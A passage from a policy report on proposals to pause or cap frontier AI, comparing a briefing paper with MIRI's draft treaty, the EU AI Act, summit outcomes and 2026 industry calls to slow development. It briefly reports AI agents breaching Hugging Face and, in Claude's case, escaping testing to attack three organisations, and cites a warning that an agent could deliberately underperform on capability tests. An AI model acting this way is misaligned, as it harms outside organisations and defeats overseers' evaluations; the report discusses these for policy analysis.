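In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) looked at how arms-control and environmental treaties end and found none with specific criteria for ending the whole agreement. Conditions that track the real danger are usually hard to verify, and "proven safe" and "compelling evidence" both have this problem. Finke recommends a fixed initial period and a new organisation, set up at the start, to specify when development could safely resume. Under this proposal, states could also leave in extraordinary circumstances on four months'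 notice, about as long as the fastest builders have taken to complete a frontier data centre. Miotti's draft requires six months' notice, which could leave its members bound while an outsider caught up.

Behrens and Conjecture both put the burden of proof on developers, use compute to identify risky models and expect to lower their thresholds over time. These ideas were common among people worried about AI in 2023 and 2024, so the overlap does not show that one proposal came from the other. No documented connection between Behrens and Conjecture has been found. Her published career history does not include Conjecture, and none of the briefing paper's links leads to the company's work.

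### The cap in 2025

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues published a draft agreement with the same limit of 10^24 FLOP. It came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence. The United States and China would lead the coalition. The agreement would make training above the limit illegal and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. Unlike Miotti's treaty, it would let people keep using existing models.

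Keeping the cap at 10^24 FLOP allows more capable AI over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a cap meant to hold AI at what 10^24 FLOP could achieve in late 2023 should have fallen to about 10^23 FLOP by late 2025.

Falling compute requirements also threaten enforcement. The agreement would forbid anyone to keep more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside monitored facilities. If each chip performs 10^15 operations a second continuously, 16 would need about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP. If the compute required then fell to a third of its previous level each year for four more years, the same chips could train an equally capable model in about nine days.

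MIRI proposes restricting research into better AI algorithms as well, which neither Miotti's treaty nor the briefing paper does directly. Inspectors would interview researchers and rely partly on whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues think this is practical because only thousands, or tens of thousands, of people have the necessary skills. They admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, and that governments could misuse the power to track researchers and chips.

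The halt might last for decades. Conditions for ending it could include a record of solving alignment problems over several years and an expert consensus that the methods work on superintelligence. Scher and colleagues accept that governments do not yet have the political will for this. Their stated goal is a full halt, which they propose to approach in stages, beginning with transparency and confidence-building between states.

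## How did governments and critics of pausing respond?

A brief search found no direct response to the briefing paper from EU institutions, summit governments, the press or online forums. Governments' later actions only partly match its recommendations. Critics of a general moratorium have made arguments that also apply to Behrens's proposal.

### What governments and companies agreed at Seoul

The governments that met in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024 did not prohibit any kind of AI system. In *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (Australian Government, 2024), leaders treated safety as one of three aims, alongside innovation and inclusivity. In the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (Office of the President of the Republic of Korea, 2024), ten countries and the EU, but not China, also affirmed the importance of coordinating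 their safety research.

On the second day, ministers came closer to what Behrens and her co-authors wanted. They pledged to identify thresholds at which a frontier model's risks would be severe without safeguards, and they listed the ability to evade human oversight among the capabilities to watch. But they meant thresholds of risk, gave no figure for compute, and left setting the thresholds for later.

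Sixteen technology companies also promised to publish safety frameworks, state which risks they considered intolerable, and not develop or deploy a model if they could not keep the risks below that level. This resembles Behrens's prohibition in that development would stop until the developer had adequate safeguards, but each company sets its own limit and decides whether it has met it. Freshfields, a law firm, thought it particularly significant that both Chinese and American companies had joined. Mark Brakel, policy director of the Future of Life Institute, said that "goodwill alone is not sufficient". His argument is stronger because, as Miotti and Wasil had warned, competition tempts companies to drop voluntary policies.

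Brakel's institute had issued the 2023 open letter, but its most prominent request at Seoul was modest. In *Statement in the run-up to the Seoul AI Safety Summit*, Bello (2024) asked governments to appoint a coordinator for collaboration between their AI safety institutes. Behrens and her co-authors asked for far more.

### The summits after Seoul

The briefing paper called for summits twice a year, focused mainly on catastrophic risk. Governments met less and less often, and the summits' official names reflect the change in subject.

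| Summit | Date | Months since the previous summit |
|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Summit, Bletchley Park | November 2023 | – |
| AI Seoul Summit | May 2024 | 6 |
| AI Action Summit, Paris | February 2025 | 9 |
| AI Impact Summit, New Delhi | February 2026 | 12 |

According to Allen's *The AI Seoul Summit*, French officials had said in advance that safety would be only one of five topics in Paris. About 60 countries signed the Paris statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and the United Kingdom declined. The American vice-president, JD Vance, told the summit that he had come to talk about AI opportunity and not AI safety. India then organised its summit around seven themes, one of which was safe and trusted AI.

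Leaders at Seoul named no host to follow France, as the briefing paper had asked them to. India's turn became public only in Paris.

Behrens and colleagues' request to keep catastrophic risk central failed most clearly. They also wanted the participants to invite more countries, which may have worked against that request. Most countries have no frontier AI company, so their governments have more reason to discuss access to the technology than the dangers of building it.

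### The EU's compute threshold

The EU had already chosen the same compute threshold, 10^25 FLOP. Behrens and her co-authors wrote that theirs built on the reporting requirements in the EU's AI Act, which begin at that level, and in an American executive order, which began at 10^26 FLOP. The EU's member states gave the Act final approval on 21 May 2024, the day the summit opened. President Trump revoked the American order in January 2025.

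Under the AI Act, the Commission presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10^25 FLOP to train it. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that figure, or of learning that it will. The developer may argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission decides. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, for example because it has very many users, and can change the threshold.

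A developer whose model counts as a systemic risk must test it, including by trying to make it misbehave, and reduce the risks it finds. The developer must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. If it does these things, it may train and sell the model. It may also publish the parameters, though it loses the lighter paperwork that the Act allows for smaller open models.

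The briefing paper would have forbidden the release of Llama 3.1 405B. The EU's rules would require Meta to test such a model and report on it, but would not stop its release. The Act also lets a developer seek an exception for a single model. The briefing paper has no such procedure, though the note on the current web version of Behrens and colleagues' paper would raise the threshold for everyone once models at or above it are considered safe.

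### The first enforcement cases

Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of a company's yearly sales. The Commission's first cases may concern AI agents. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Anthropic said its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

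The Commission asked both companies for more information in October. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or be delayed until January. A spokesperson confirmed only that officials were assessing the companies' replies.

The Act may not cover the two incidents, because it exempts research and both occurred during tests. Lawyers were already disputing what the Act covers in October, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

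This legal doubt matters for Behrens's case because the Act mainly covers models that companies put on the market, whereas she and her co-authors wanted to prevent companies from building a dangerous agent at all. An agent that breaks out of a test does its damage before anyone sells it, so the incidents support the paper's view that safety measures must come before development. They give weaker support to its theory of hidden goals, since an agent may break into someone else's computer simply to finish the task its testers set.

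CFG has put more emphasis on what Europe can build. In *Building CERN for AI* (2025), it proposed a public institution that would pool computing power and researchers to develop trustworthy AI. It has not withdrawn the 2024 recommendations, which remain on its website.

### Would a pause backfire?

Opponents of a general moratorium argue that it could make AI more dangerous. Safety researchers learn by trying their ideas on real models, and a pause would confine them to models they can already control fairly well. Chips would keep improving in the meantime unless the pause covered hardware too. If the computing power a dollar buys doubles every two and a half years, a dollar would buy 16 times as much after ten years. Once governments lifted the pause, companies could use this extra computing power, called a compute overhang, to train much stronger models almost at once, leaving little time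 to notice and correct mistakes.

A pause might also favour less careful developers. If only some countries stopped, researchers and investors could move to the others, and the people least worried about safety would probably go first.

One reply is to raise capability in steps rather than stop and restart once, so that less of an overhang builds up. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing for himself, prefers a system in which developers need approval for each new level of capability and safety research continues throughout. He concedes that rival countries would find this hard to arrange. Inspectors would need to see each national project's most sensitive secrets, and the United States would expect anything it showed them to reach China.

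Behrens's ban avoids most of the overhang problem. Companies could keep training large models under regulation, so they would use new chips as they arrived, and researchers would have strong models to study. However, those models would grow more capable throughout the ban, and anyone who broke it might be able to quickly turn one into a long-term planner.

The other two complaints fully apply to her ban. It would keep researchers from studying real LTPAs, and the paper includes no plan for dealing with a country that refuses to join.

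### Could a pause become permanent?

Critics expect an AI pause to become permanent if its end depends on proof of safety, because nobody yet knows how to supply that proof. Scientists soon lifted their 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA, the splicing of genes from different organisms, but Germany's 2011 moratorium on nuclear energy, which was meant to last three months, became part of the country's permanent exit from nuclear power.

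This objection is more serious for Behrens's prohibition than for a pause of fixed length, which has an end date. Carlsmith offers a way to weigh the harm of waiting. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, or 0.75%, and he assumes a yearly risk of about 0.1% of an existential catastrophe from something other than AI. If safe superintelligence would prevent those deaths and remove that risk, another year of delay improves humanity's chances if it lowers the risk from AI by more than 0.1 percentage points. To improve the chances of the average person alive today, it has to lower the risk from AI by more than 0.75 points.

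Waiting passes both tests if a year of research cuts the risk of an AI catastrophe from 10% to 9%, but fails both if a later year cuts it only from 2% to 1.95%, even though a 2% risk is still alarming.

Carlsmith concludes that a delay of at least a few years would probably be worthwhile in a world that could start and stop it sensibly. But he warns against requiring formal proof or overwhelming consensus before development resumes, because such a standard doesn't account for how much each further year of delay achieves. The same objection applies to requiring that AI be "proven safe".

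Behrens and her co-authors have a partial answer because their ban covers only one class of system. People would still benefit from other AI, so they would lose less from each year of delay than under a general moratorium. The difference depends on whether the most valuable work, in medicine for example, turns out to need agents that plan over long periods.

### Who would enforce it?

The Internet Governance Project, a research group at Georgia Tech, considers a global pause unworkable. IGP (2026) argues that every government and computer company would have to comply, and that each would have a strong incentive to cheat. Nobody could force a large state to obey. An effective pause would require systematic surveillance and control of computing worldwide.

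Better algorithms would make a pause harder to enforce. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of the leader's compute would catch up with a leader that had stopped in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth would catch up in about four and a half. Preventing this for long would require controls on research like those MIRI proposed, and Carlsmith finds the necessary surveillance frightening. His greatest worry about restraint is that it could concentrate power, especially if one country enforced it by military dominance.

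He is more hopeful about regulation within a country, where the regulator does not need to control the technology. The American aviation authority, for example, certifies aircraft without building any. He also thinks a large international coalition could hold back the most dangerous systems for at least a few years by controlling compute.

Carlsmith also disputes the idea that every state is bound to cheat. In his example, humanity has a 50% chance of extinction if your country rushes to build superintelligence first, 60% if a rival does, and 10% if both go slowly. Rushing lowers the risk from 60% to 50% if you expect the rival to rush, but raises it from 10% to 50% if you expect the rival to hold back. Each country therefore has good reason to wait as long as it trusts the other to wait. The argument fails if one government does not believe in the danger, which Carlsmith accepts could easily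 happen.

Behrens and her co-authors did not explain how their ban could work without a global enforcer, which they had not asked for. The ban might need closer inspection than a cap on compute, because officials can look for large data centres, whereas a company might turn an existing model into a long-term planner with a little further training.

### Should a pause wait for a warning sign?

Some people who favour restraint oppose stopping immediately. They want regulators to choose tests in advance, such as whether an AI agent can copy itself to other computers and keep running without help. A company whose model did too well would have to stop until it could show that its safeguards were adequate. Waiting would give researchers better models to study. Politicians might also accept such a rule more readily, because it would not require anyone to give up something they were already doing.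 The drawback is that a dangerous model would already exist by the time the tests detected it.

The briefing paper's prohibition has a condition for ending but none for starting, so it would apply immediately, to systems that regulators cannot yet identify. A measurable trigger would fix that and supply the missing limit on capability. But it would sacrifice some of the precaution that Behrens and her co-authors wanted because, as Cohen warned, an agent that can recognise a test could deliberately do badly on it.

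### The debate in 2026

In 2026 the companies building frontier AI took up the idea of slowing down. Anthropic wrote on 4 June that it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing development, and promised to research the systems this would need. IGP replied that the hard part is getting rival states to commit, and that knowing what to build was never the obstacle.

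American officials were by then intervening in individual releases. Two days before Anthropic's post, the Trump administration had ordered agencies to develop classified tests to decide which models needed attention. Developers could then voluntarily let the government examine those models for up to 30 days before release. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full rollout of one of its own models after officials found similar capabilities in it. These decisions depended on a model's capabilities and restricted access to it without stopping its development.

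On 28 July, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI development. Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They turned to governments because, they said, competition kept any one company or country from slowing down alone.

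Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further in September, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers must improve their models more slowly. Within hours, the four biggest laboratories had endorsed a slower pace, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed that commercial competition was dangerous but questioned whether the industry should police itself, noting that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow.

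Amodei followed this in November with an outline for legislation. He proposed a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model could help build the next one, and suggested letting the government block training or releases, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026), which summarises an Axios report. The wait is meant to prevent runaway self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems ever faster. Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait for itself. It also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, according to *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (Parekh, 2026).

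The plan drew criticism from both sides. David Sacks, a White House adviser, called it regulatory capture, meaning that a company was shaping the rules to suit itself. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thought 14 days almost worthless. He compared Anthropic to someone driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon who offers to slow to 85, when the only safe choice is to stop.

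In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects stopping as "both infeasible and undesirable". He says that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that developers can make it safe. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible. Behrens and her co-authors reverse the burden of proof, at least for LTPAs. They would not let development begin while nobody knows whether developers can build LTPAs safely, whereas Amodei would let it continue at a slower pace.
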